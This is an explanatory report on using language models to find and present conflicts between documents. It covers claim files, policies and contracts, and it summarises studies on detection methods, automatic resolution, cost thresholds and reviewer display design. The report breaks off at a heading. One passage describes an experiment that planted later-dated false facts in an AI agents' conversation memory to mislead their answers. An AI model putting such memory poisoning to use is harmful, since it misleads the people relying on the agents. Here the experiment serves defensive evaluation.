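A model that finds one inconsistency may miss another. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined short documents in pairs so that each text contained two planted errors. Even with several answers pooled, GPT-4o quoted 39% of the planted sentences overall and quoted both in only 5% of the texts.

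Their method for finding more is called redact-and-retry:

1. The model reads the document, decides whether it contradicts itself, and quotes the contradictory sentences.
2. If it reports a contradiction, a program deletes those sentences.
3. The model reads the shortened document and answers the same question.
4. The cycle repeats until the model reports no contradiction.
5. The program pools the sentences from all the readings.
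6. As an optional last step, the model reads only the pooled sentences and keeps those it considers truly inconsistent. It must keep at least one.

The researchers tested the method on 449 short documents, averaging 38 sentences, with one planted error in each. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Method | Planted sentence quoted | Sentences quoted per detected document |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 53.6% | 2.1 |
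| Redact-and-retry | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| Redact-and-retry with the last step | 57.1% | 2.3 |

Retrying found more of the planted sentences but tripled the text for the reviewer to check. The last step removed most of the extra text, but also more than half of the gain in planted sentences found. With the weaker Llama 3.2 90B, it removed the whole gain.

The method also can't correct a wrong first answer about whether the document contains any contradiction. GPT-4o missed 24% of the documents that contained a contradiction and reported one in 40% of those that didn't.

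Deleting quoted text could also hide conflicts in claim files. Suppose a third document in the injury claim gives the date as 5 March. If the model quotes only the hospital's and employer's dates in the first reading, the program deletes both, and no other date is left for 5 March to contradict. A developer could prevent this by leaving the text in place and giving the model a list of the conflicts it has already reported.

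The last step has a similar weakness. The model no longer has the rest of the document as input, so it can't account for, say, an exception in the next clause that reconciles two rules.

### Rules with exceptions

Exceptions caused trouble even when the model had the whole text. Xie and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They compared four ways of using Claude Opus 5, among others, and two people checked every report.

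| Method | Reports | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole text, read by an AI agent | 9 | 0 |
| Related rules in groups, simple request | 221 | 3 |
| Related rules in groups, evidence required | 13 | 5 |

When Claude read the whole text at once, it often noticed a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. The most successful method turned the text into 405 separate rules and attached the examples and exceptions needed to interpret each one. It then sorted rules on related topics into 32 groups of 5 to 26. For every inconsistency in a group, Claude had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that the surrounding text did not resolve the conflict.

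In one valid report, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. The model can't follow both the rule to translate without comment and the rule to point out false premises.

In FIND, by contrast, more than half of GPT-5's extra suggestions were real. Most FIND errors are about facts and numbers, which rarely have exceptions. An insurer should therefore expect many more false alarms from a single reading of its policy library than of a claim file. Nobody knows how many inconsistencies the Model Spec contains, so the comparison can't show how many each method missed.

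### Grouping documents by the answer they support

When several documents disagree, the reviewer also needs to know which ones support each answer. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, using ConfRAG, a set of 1,814 questions with about ten web pages each. The pages explicitly contradicted each other on 57.2% of the questions. The researchers chose controversial questions, so this figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary files contain conflicts.

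The model received five pages per question and had to group them by answer, state each answer and list the reasons. One question was whether people with a cold should avoid dairy. According to one page, they should because milk can increase mucus, but two others contradicted it. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Grouping | Answers | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 |
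| People | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 |

The scores for answers and reasons rely on matching keywords, so a correct answer in different words can score zero. This may be why even people scored low. GPT-4.1 came fairly close to the human score on answers.

The gap in grouping may also be smaller than it looks. A response scored zero if it left out a page or put one in two groups, as 24% of GPT-4.1's responses did. If the average includes those zeros, as the paper's discussion implies, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.61 on the rest. A program could catch these mistakes and have the model try again. Yuan and colleagues argue instead that the main problem is reasoning about conflicting evidence.

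The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers told the models how many different answers to look for. Even so, GPT-4.1's score for answers fell from 0.48 with two answers to 0.32 with four. The injury claim has only two dates, so it is one of the easier cases. Both models are old, and current ones would probably score higher.

### Conflicts between images and text

Claim files often include photographs, which can contradict the text. For example, a photo might show damage on the left side of a car when the form puts it on the right. FIND does not test for conflicts with images. In *CrossCheck-Bench*, Tian, Si and colleagues (2025) planted conflicts between pictures and text in online product listings and similar material, then asked 14,690 questions about them. People answered 95.2% correctly, while GPT-4.1, the best of 13 models, answered 76.8% correctly.

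Most models could recognize a single item, such as a logo, but did worse when they had to combine several clues. Telling them to reason step by step helped only slightly. These models are out of date.

Training a model for one narrow task can work much better. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a model trained to check one type of medical report flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items and only 0.6% of the consistent ones. But half of the test items were inconsistent, far more than a hospital would normally see.

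### When one reading is enough

One reading by a strong model is a sensible first check for a short claim file that consists mostly of facts. GPT-5.5 found 92% and 83% of the planted errors in the two kinds of FIND document that averaged 10,000 to 12,000 tokens. A conflict like the one between 3 March and 13 March should be among the easier ones to find, but a model could still miss it.

A second model can help, because models miss different errors. Lovering and colleagues deliberately put an error into a draft of their own paper, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it but GPT-5 did not. The two models also found five errors that the researchers had not noticed. Neither model reported a table with its columns in the wrong order, even after several runs, and a person found it later.

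Longer files need more than one reading. An insurer could divide a long file by subject, so that one reading covers every passage about the injury and another covers every passage about pay. Each reading stays short, but a conflict between a passage about the injury and one about pay would go unnoticed unless another reading covered the whole file. Tables with many rows need a program to check the sums, and policies with many exceptions need related rules grouped with their context.

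Large collections still need a search. The police library that Baker and colleagues used has roughly 12 million tokens, more than 100 times the limit in the FIND tests. Models in those tests missed many errors even in much shorter texts.

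## Choosing which conflicts go to a person and who resolves them

Real conflicts are rare among the pairs of passages that a conflict check compares, so even a fairly accurate check can flag more false conflicts than real ones. Suppose 20 of 4,000 pairs are real conflicts, and a check finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs. It would flag 16 real conflicts and about 80 false ones.

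| | Real conflicts | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 3,900 |

The reviewer gets 96 flags, and only one in six is real. Better recall would hardly change this, since a check that found every conflict would still produce 20 real flags and 80 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would help much more, because only about 20 false flags would remain and 44% of all flags would be real.

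### When a flag is worth a reviewer's time

A simple rule is to flag a pair when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review:

p × r × L > c

A flagged conflict is worth reviewing when p × r × L > c, where p is the chance that the conflict is real, r is the chance that the reviewer then prevents an error, L is the loss from the error and c is the cost of the review. If a review costs $15, an error costs $5,000 and r is 0.6, p has to be above 15 ÷ (0.6 × 5,000), or 0.005. At those values, a flag is worth reviewing if more than one in 200 like it are real.

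In the example, 20 of the 4,000 pairs are real conflicts, a rate of exactly 0.005, so reviewing every pair would cost $60,000 and save $60,000. Reviewing only the 96 flagged pairs costs $1,440 and saves $48,000. The 3,904 unflagged pairs include four real conflicts, so reviewing one of them saves about $3 on average, less than the $15 the review costs.

The threshold falls as the loss grows. p has to be above 0.125 for an error that costs $200, but only above 0.0005 for one that costs $50,000. An insurer could therefore send doubtful flags to a reviewer on large claims but not on small ones.

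### What the formula leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is that false flags use up reviewers' attention. It treats r as fixed, but reviewers who see many false flags may start to skip real ones. Researchers have measured this effect, called alert fatigue, in hospitals.

Suppose a looser setting raises recall to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 10%, so the reviewer gets 19 real flags and 398 false ones. If r stays at 0.6, the saving after review costs rises from $46,560 to $50,745. If r falls to 0.5, the saving is only $41,245. The looser setting becomes the worse choice once r drops below about 0.56.

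The value of r also depends on how often the AI was wrong before review. If it followed the right document in half of the conflicts, those files contain no error to prevent, and r can't be above 0.5. The formula also doesn't count errors that the review causes.

An insurer can measure these effects by recording what reviewers do. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends counting how often reviewers correct a machine error, accept one, change a correct output, or escalate a case that remains ambiguous.

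Reviewers also have limited time. If each flag takes 15 minutes, 96 flags take 24 hours. A team with only eight hours available should start with the flags that have the highest p × r × L, and it will run out of time well before the value of a review falls to $15.

The formula also requires a reasonable estimate of p. Grouping past flags by type and calculating what share of each group were real conflicts gives a better estimate than a model's stated confidence.

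### Blocking documents and warning about answers

Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab built a system that runs a blocking conflict check when a document enters the collection and an advisory check when the system answers a question (*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*).

The blocking check has five steps:

1. For each new passage, a similarity search finds the 30 nearest passages and keeps those that come from other files and have a similarity above 0.55.
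2. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, judges each pair. The prompt tells it to look for claims about the same entity, measure and period before deciding whether they disagree.
3. If the judge finds a conflict, the system withholds the new passage and puts all of that passage's conflicts into one review item, with both texts and the judge's reasoning.
4. The user keeps the existing passage, keeps the new one and removes the old, keeps both, or writes a replacement.
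5. The system records the conflict and the user's choice in an audit log.

The advisory check compares the five passages the system is about to use in an answer. If it finds a conflict, it attaches a warning but doesn't stop the answer. When a user has chosen to keep both passages, the system tags them and later reports the conflict without judging it again.

Zahweh and colleagues made only the first check blocking because the system can still keep a new passage out of the collection at that point, while stopping an answer would be more disruptive. The blocking check also deals with each conflict once, before it can affect any answer. But users have to resolve conflicts before they know whether anyone will ask about them.

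The blocking check suits a policy library better than a claim file. When a new policy replaces an old one, removing the old text is usually right. In the injury claim, the employer's report and the hospital note are both evidence, so the only safe choice is to keep both. The conflict would then stay open until a reviewer saw the advisory warning.

### From sentence pairs to PDFs

Zahweh and colleagues tested the blocking judge on increasingly realistic material.

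| Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs from FEVER | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| Sentence pairs from SICK, another standard test | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| Wikipedia passages compared with six claims at once | 81.9% | 84.3% |
| Passages from PDF documents | 95.1% | 78.7% |

Adding claims to the new passage caused more false alarms but few additional missed conflicts. With one claim, precision was 92.1% and recall 85.3%. With six, precision fell by about ten points and recall by one. On real contradictions from Wikipedia, the judge detected 75.2% of the explicit ones but only 53.6% of those that required some reasoning.

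In the PDFs, the conflicts that the judge missed were typically between passages identical except for one name or number. The judge detected the difference but classified it as unimportant. It could make the same mistake with two accident reports that differ only in the date.

Precision was as high as 95.1% partly because conflicts were very common in this test. Of the 617 pairs that reached the judge, 221 were real conflicts. The judge wrongly flagged 9 of the other 396, a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. If the same judge examined 4,000 pairs with 20 real conflicts, it would raise about 16 correct flags and 90 false ones, and its precision would be about 15%.

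Even that may be optimistic, because 333 of the 396 pairs were near-copies of unchanged text, which are easy to recognize as consistent. The judge wrongly flagged 4 of the 63 pairs from unrelated documents, or 6%. That sample is small, but a policy library contains many such pairs.

The system was set to ignore conflicts that the judge reported with confidence below 0.40. Zahweh and colleagues chose this low threshold because a false alarm gives the user one extra decision to make, while a missed conflict enters the collection unnoticed. But on the sentence pairs, the judge's confidence in a reported conflict was always between 0.85 and 0.99, so the threshold never changed a result. A developer who wanted fewer false alarms would have to change the prompt or add another check.

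The advisory check used a different prompt, meant to be stricter. It required the two passages to concern the same entity, period and attribute and to give values that couldn't both be true. It was no more precise, and its recall was only 52.0% when a passage contained six claims. Zahweh and colleagues recommend using the blocking prompt for both checks.

In use, the advisory check gave a warning for 81% of the questions whose retrieved passages included both versions of the relevant fact, and for 14% of the questions whose passages contained no conflict. It needed about ten calls to the judge for each answer.

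### Fewer wrong passages but uncertain gains in accuracy

To test the effect on answers, Zahweh and colleagues made 100 documents and a revised version of each, in which they replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. They asked 500 questions, 200 of them about an altered passage. The table shows the results for those 200. For the last column, a second model reordered the search results before the system answered.

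| Documents in the collection | Altered passage retrieved | Correct answers | Correct answers with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0% | 66.5% | 62.5% |
| Originals and revisions | 85.0% | 61.0% | 51.0% |
| Both, after the blocking check | 18.0% | 63.5% | 56.5% |

The check kept most of the altered passages away from the model, but accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, or 5.5 with reordering. Neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.33 and p = 0.051), so the test doesn't establish that the check improves accuracy. The share of answers containing the altered value did fall significantly, from 3.5% to 0.5%.

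That share was small from the start because many of the altered values were implausible and the model could reject them. The main harm was that the model declined to answer more often. A wrong injury date in a claim file is usually plausible, so real conflicts could do more harm and a check could prevent more of it.

However, a simulated user made the decisions. It resolved every real conflict correctly and kept both passages at every false alarm, so the results are an upper bound on what this check would achieve with real users. If a real user had chosen a revised passage, the system would have deleted the correct one, and every later answer would have relied on the wrong version.

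### Letting the model choose the more reliable source

Many researchers take the opposite approach and have the system resolve the conflict itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, built a system that first classifies each conflict. If the sources are from different periods, it prefers the latest. If they express opinions, it presents all of them. If they disagree about a fact, a language model scores each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. Criteria on which the documents differ most get the most weight. The system then chooses the document with the highest score:

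score = d₂ ÷ (d₁ + d₂)

Here d₁ is the document's distance from an ideal document and d₂ is its distance from the worst possible one. A document 0.2 from the ideal and 0.6 from the worst scores 0.75.

On 200 factual conflicts, this method chose the same source as people 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a language model that simply picked a source and 53.4% for random choice. The whole system's answers were correct 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points more often than those of the best rival. A cautious correction for the AI grader's apparent preference for annotated answers reduces this gain to between 3.1 and 3.7 points.

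Authority and recency together made up more than half the weight, but neither helps much with the injury claim. A hospital is an authority on the injury itself, but it may have learned the date from the patient.

### Choosing by date or by repetition

Preferring the newest document works if the system uses the right date. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each with its revision date and a supposed download date (*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*). One download date matched the date in the question, and the other was a day later. Swapping the download dates left the evidence unchanged but lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 points. Telling the models to ignore the download dates did not solve the problem.

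GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were far more reliable. The swap changed their accuracy on the Wikipedia pages by less than 3 points. An insurer that uses a smaller model should still check whether the model confuses a document's scan date with the date it was written.

A program can also choose the version before the model sees either one. For questions about the earlier date, selecting the latest version that existed on that date raised the open models' accuracy by 15 to 31 points. This method requires knowing that the two texts are versions of the same document, and it can discard a later correction. It would not settle the injury claim, because the hospital note does not replace the employer's report.

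Older models also gave recency too much influence. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) added invented publication dates to passages and had seven models rank them. A newer date moved passages up by as many as 95 places. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), small open models favored newer sources more consistently than they followed explicit notes that a source was incomplete or corrupted.

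Choosing the answer that appears most often has a different weakness, because one source's claim may be counted more than once. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting facts about invented people and organizations. The models generally preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's.

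The models mostly kept their preference for the government when the claim appeared only once but was attributed to two social media users. Repeating the text therefore influenced them much more than adding a source. A system could avoid much of this effect by merging copied passages before giving them to a model. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

### Debate between models

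Another method is to have several copies of a model debate the answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave each copy one document. Each copy proposed an answer, another model summarized the proposals, and the copies could revise their answers over up to three rounds.

The hardest test combined ambiguous questions, false documents and irrelevant ones. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct answer and no false one. Debate met this standard on 26% to 34% of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 21% to 33% when one model read everything together. Performance fell as the researchers added more false documents. The models are old, so current ones may do better, but a debate about the injury date would still have only the same two documents.

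Whether a debate between AI agents helps can depend on which claims the system gives them. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, planted false facts in a store of past conversations and dated them 30 days later than the true ones. Three AI agents then discussed each question, and a fourth model gave the answer. The agents received only the top-ranked claim in one version, and all the competing claims with details of where each came from in the other.

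Passing on all the claims raised the answers' F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.116 to 0.456. The number of successful false facts fell from 22 to 7 out of 122. Both versions used about the same amount of text.

This is good evidence against discarding one side before anyone has considered it, although it comes from a single model. It doesn't show that a person should make the final choice, because the agents that benefited were AI models. Giving the agents the whole conversation also worked better than any version that relied on search, so it may be best to supply a short claim file in full.

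Khan and colleagues also tested a filter meant to reject untrustworthy facts as they entered the store. It gave higher scores to facts about people and things that the store already contained. All of the planted facts met that condition, but only 53% of the correct answers did. The filter rejected 3 of the 122 false facts and made the answers worse. A similar filter on a claim file could favor a false date that fits the rest of the file over a true one that doesn't.

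### Measuring the disagreement before answering

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to answer directly, report a conflict or abstain. The system starts from how strongly each passage supports each possible answer, whereas Han and colleagues' abstention score starts from a model's confidence in its answer.

A small model reads each passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score, e. The system turns these scores into a belief in each answer and a remaining uncertainty:

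belief = e ÷ S, uncertainty = M ÷ S

M is the number of candidate answers, and S is the total evidence plus M. Suppose there are two candidate dates, and the hospital note gets an evidence score of 8 for 13 March and 0 for 3 March. S is then 10, so the belief in 13 March is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. If the employer's report gets the opposite scores, the belief in 3 March from that report is also 0.8.

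The system then combines the passages. The conflict, K, is the product of the two opposing beliefs, or 0.64. The combined uncertainty is:

U = h + λK

Here h is the product of the two uncertainties, or 0.04, and λ controls how much of the conflict counts as uncertainty. With the default λ of 0.6, U is 0.42. The system answers directly if U is below 0.35, reports the disagreement if U is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if U is above 0.65. In this case it would report both dates. With λ at zero, U would be only 0.04 and the system would answer directly.

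The method has a weakness when a file contains copies, such as three hospital notes with the same scores. The system combines passages one at a time, and the order affects the result.

| Order | Uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Three hospital notes, then the employer's report | 0.48 | Reports the disagreement |
| Employer's report, then three hospital notes | 0.08 | Answers "13 March" |

In the second order, each new note reduces the uncertainty that the first conflict created. If staff had copied the date in two of the notes, the system would hide a real conflict. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats all sources as equally reliable, but the formula also treats every copy as independent evidence.

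The main test used questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence. The share of answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim was 34.8%, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, the best of the older systems tested. The "conflict resolution rate" rose from 35.2% to 51.2%, but the name is misleading because the rate counts answers that mention the disagreement and describe the competing claims, whether or not anyone finds out which is right.

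EvidentialRAG abstained on 39.2% of these questions, compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG. If every abstention went to a person, reviewers would have considerably more work. Raising the two cutoffs to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced abstentions to 28.4% and unsupported answers to 32.1%, but the share of answers that reported the conflict also fell by about 3 points. The default cutoffs therefore may not be best for an insurer with few reviewers.

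### Whether a person or a model should decide

Once the check has found a real conflict, sending it to a person is worth the cost if:

(eₘ − eₚ) × L > c

Here eₘ is how often the model picks the wrong source and eₚ is how often a person does. If a wrong choice loses $5,000 and a review costs $15, review is worth the cost when the person's error rate is more than 0.3 percentage points below the model's. ConflictRAG chose a different source than people did in 17.3% of its factual conflicts. If that were its error rate on claims, a reviewer with an error rate below 17.0% would be worth the cost.

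A careful reviewer who can call the employer should manage that easily, but a hurried one might not. The best argument for automatic resolution is that a model picking the right source 83% of the time would do better than reviewers who prevent only 60% of the errors, as in the earlier calculation. Models also cost less and can apply the same rule to thousands of files.

Whether a conflict should go to a person depends on whether the documents contain enough information to settle it. In the ConflictRAG test, people could judge which source was more credible, but nothing in the injury file shows which date is right. A reviewer can get new evidence by calling the employer or asking the hospital where its date came from. An AI system could do the same only if the insurer let it contact people.

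Mistakes in automatic resolution can also go unnoticed, because the reviewer may never see the rejected document. The system in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) avoids this by keeping both values with citations, listing them in a section for conflicts and leaving the decision to a person. However, in the paper's example, one section of a document sets a probation period of 90 days, and another sets 60 days for part-time employees. The second is probably an exception to the first, so a person would spend time on a conflict that isn't real.

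An insurer can use different methods for different kinds of conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) classifies conflicts by cause, such as outdated information or misinformation, and defines the right kind of response for each. In claims work, a program could choose between two versions of a policy if their effective dates are on record. If two doctors' opinions differ, the summary should give both. If two records give different dates for an injury, the conflict should go to a person.

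Two contradictory policy clauses may cause the same conflict in hundreds of claims. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a system that can send a case to a person, reuse an earlier decision, apply an approved rule or escalate the case. Reusing decisions saves time, but the system may treat two different situations as the same. For example, a decision to apply the 2026 deadline would be wrong if the system reused it for a 2025 injury.

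An insurer should have people check a random sample of any conflicts it resolves automatically. If they check 100 and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At $5,000 per mistake, that rate would cost an average of $150 per conflict, ten times the $15 cost of a review. Showing that the error rate is below 0.3%, where the expected loss equals the cost of a review, would take about 1,000 checks without a mistake.

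## Showing a conflict to the reviewer

An insurer could show a reviewer the conflict over the injury date as a single line, "Possible conflict: date of injury", or show both documents in full. The single line leaves the reviewer to search the file, but a busy reviewer may read neither document if given both. Few researchers have compared the options in between, and much of the relevant evidence comes from work on shopping, hospitals and scientific papers, so it applies only loosely to claim files.

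### ContraVis and its linked paragraphs

Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRAVIS*, describe a system for lawyers who review contracts. It turns a contract into a graph, a network in which each paragraph is a point, and draws two kinds of links:

- A cross-reference link joins a paragraph that mentions, say, "Section 3.2" to that section.
- A similarity link joins two paragraphs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80.

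GPT-4.1 receives the paragraphs and their links and lists possible contradictions, with exact quotes. The lawyer then works with four views:

- The contract view highlights the conflicting text.
- The list of candidates gives each one's type, a short assessment, the quotes and a confidence score from 0 to 100.
- A diagram shows the paragraphs linked to the selected one and can bring distant paragraphs side by side.
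- A chat answers questions about the selected paragraph and the ones linked to it.

The diagram uses the same links that the model received, so a lawyer can see why the system connected two clauses 40 pages apart. In most RAG systems, the reviewer never sees which other text the model had when it judged a passage. But if two contradictory paragraphs use different words and neither cites the other, the model has no link prompting it to compare them, and the diagram won't show the lawyer a connection either.

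Sante and colleagues planted five contradictions in each of four contracts and compared ContraVis with the same model working without the links.

| Contract | Found without links | Found with links | Extra candidates without links | Extra candidates with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pages | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 31 pages | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 47 pages | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 55 pages | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
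| Total | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 6 | 13 |

Most of the difference came from the two longest contracts. Precision hardly changed, at 57% without the links and 54% with them, so a lawyer using ContraVis would have twice as many candidates to check, and about the same share would be worth the effort. True precision could be higher, because any candidate that didn't overlap a planted contradiction counted as a false positive, even if it was a real contradiction in the original contract.

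However, the test favors the links. To write the planted contradictions, GPT-4.1 started from the paragraphs with the most links and received the paragraphs linked to them, so contradictions between unlinked paragraphs were unlikely to appear. The sample is also small, with 95% confidence intervals for recall of about 53% to 89% with the links and 22% to 61% without them. Newer models may need the links less.

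### What three lawyers thought

Three contract lawyers from a large Brazilian firm each tried ContraVis for about 30 minutes, including the introduction. They examined a planted contradiction about late fees and bounced checks, then explored other contracts freely. All three agreed the system was easy to learn and useful for real contract review. They found that comparing the conflicting passages in context helped them judge possible contradictions better than isolated text would.

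The lawyers were less sure about adopting ContraVis. One agreed that they would use it in their own work, one was neutral, and one disagreed, preferring an AI legal assistant the firm already had. One lawyer noticed that the system sometimes flagged a rule and its exception as a contradiction. The lawyers also thought it needed more work before professional use.

A study this small is good for finding problems, such as the flagged exceptions. But this one can't show that lawyers make better or faster decisions with ContraVis, because the researchers didn't measure accuracy or time, or give the lawyers another display for comparison. Even if three randomly chosen lawyers all approved, the approval rate among lawyers in general could still be only 37%. Sante and colleagues suggest that the evidence views, and not model accuracy alone, "drive trustworthy review", but three opinions are not enough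 to establish that.

### Quotes and the text around them

Quoting both passages lets the reviewer check a conflict without relying on the model's description of it. A summary is quicker to read but can make a disagreement look smaller than it is. For the injury claim, the summary "The records give slightly different dates in March" would be true but would leave out that the policy started between the two dates. The quotes alone would leave this out too, so the display also needs a sentence explaining why the difference matters.

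A quote can mislead the reviewer if it leaves out an exception in the next clause or a heading that limits a rule to some employees. Showing the surrounding text helps, but too much of it can make the conflict hard to find. The extra text can also give the reviewer a reason to explain away a real conflict, as happened with the models that As Sami and colleagues tested.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a detailed evidence display that splits an AI answer into claims, puts evidence from scientific papers beside them, and marks claims that the papers don't support and points that the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers and engineers edited AI-written text with this display and with one that had ordinary citations. The detailed display lowered their trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they left about the same amount of text unchanged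 with both displays.

Participants also rated the detailed display as less usable. One called it "cluttered" on a laptop, with windows that showed only a line or two at a time. More than half mentioned a lack of time, which slow software made worse. The study shows that a display can make people more cautious without changing what they do. However, it did not measure whether the edits were correct, so leaving the text alone may sometimes have been reasonable.

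A sensible compromise is to show the paragraph containing each quote, any exceptions or definitions that apply to it, and a link to the full document.

### Dates and origins

A reviewer who sees only "3 March" and "13 March" has no basis for choosing between them. A hypothetical display for the injury claim could also show where each date came from.

| | Employer's report | Hospital note |
|---|---|---|
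| Text | "Date of injury: 3 March" | "Patient injured 13 March" |
| Date written | 17 March | 15 March |
| Writer | Payroll clerk | Emergency doctor |
| Writer's source | Supervisor | Patient |
| Copies in the file | None | Two later notes |

The row for the writer's source shows the reviewer that neither writer witnessed the accident and that the date in the hospital note came from the person making the claim. Without that row, the hospital note looks more authoritative because a doctor wrote it sooner after the injury. The last row keeps the reviewer from counting the copied notes as extra evidence.

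These details can also mislead. A system may show the date someone scanned a document as the date of writing, or guess the writer's source from the type of document. If the source is unknown, the display should show "unknown", since a reviewer may fill in a blank with an assumption.

Some systems also rank conflicts by the quality of their sources. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, which shows clinicians contradictions between medical studies and ranks them higher when they come from studies with stronger designs. This works in medicine because researchers broadly agree on which designs are stronger. There is no agreed ranking for an employer's report and a hospital note, and inventing one would push the reviewer toward one of the dates.

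### A confidence number

A confidence number can help a reviewer decide which flags to open first, but the display should show what the number measures. A reviewer who sees "95%" beside the injury claim may not know whether it refers to the answer "13 March" or to the chance that the conflict is real.

The ContraVis score is the model's own uncalibrated estimate. Sante and colleagues advise using it to sort candidates, not as a probability. Some scores, like those from the judge that Zahweh and colleagues tested, may vary too little to help even with sorting.

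The judge's confidence score also depends on how the system asks for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer higher confidence, and were less well calibrated, when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. A developer could therefore put the judge's verdict in a new user message and ask for the confidence score there.

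A confidence score may not improve reviewers' decisions, even if it is well calibrated. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. It also cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources and inconsistencies. This is a reason to show reviewers the two conflicting dates rather than a percentage. If the insurer also wants a number, "reviewers confirmed 30 of the last 100 flags like this one" is easier to interpret than a model's confidence estimate.

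### Before or after the AI's answer

A reviewer who reads "13 March, covered" before seeing the conflict may interpret the documents in light of that answer. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order with 278 people, who rated products after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The researchers altered some summaries to disagree with the reviews.

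The summary moved participants' opinions toward it by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.39 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two conflicted, people moved further toward the reviews. Participants consistently rated the reviews more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more.

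Opinions about cameras and dog leashes are weak evidence about claims work, where only one date is correct. Still, putting the source passages above the AI's answer takes no extra work, and this result suggests it would reduce the answer's influence on the reviewer.

A stricter design hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has chosen a date or marked the case undecided. This takes longer and doesn't remove the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own assessments first, then moved them about halfway to the AI's on average, and further under time pressure. Some of these changes may have been justified, since the AI was sometimes right.

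Hiding the AI's answer might also make reviewers more willing to leave a case open. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to give a judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and only 1% of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. "Undecided" is the right verdict on the injury date until someone calls the employer, but an "undecided" button may do little good if the AI's answer is already on the screen.

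Showing the flag first may lead the reviewer to doubt a correct answer if the flag is false. A flag that appears as soon as the file opens may also come too early. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A flag about the injury date could instead appear when the reviewer reaches the question of cover, just above the AI's answer.

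### One flag for related conflicts

If the hospital note appears in the file three times, one conflict can produce three flags. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.3 million automated reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

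If the first figure applied to conflict flags, splitting one conflict into three flags would roughly halve the chance that the reviewer acts on each (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). It may not apply, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, and those clinicians may have differed in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also found no sign that responses to a new reminder declined over time, so the number and repetition of reminders seem to matter more than how long a reminder has been in use.

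Grouping can hide information too. If a third document gives 5 March and the system adds it to a flag titled "3 March or 13 March", the reviewer may never notice it. Once grouped, three independent notes would also look the same as one note and two copies of it. The flag should therefore list every distinct value, how many documents give each one, and which of those documents are copies.

### The reviewer's verdict

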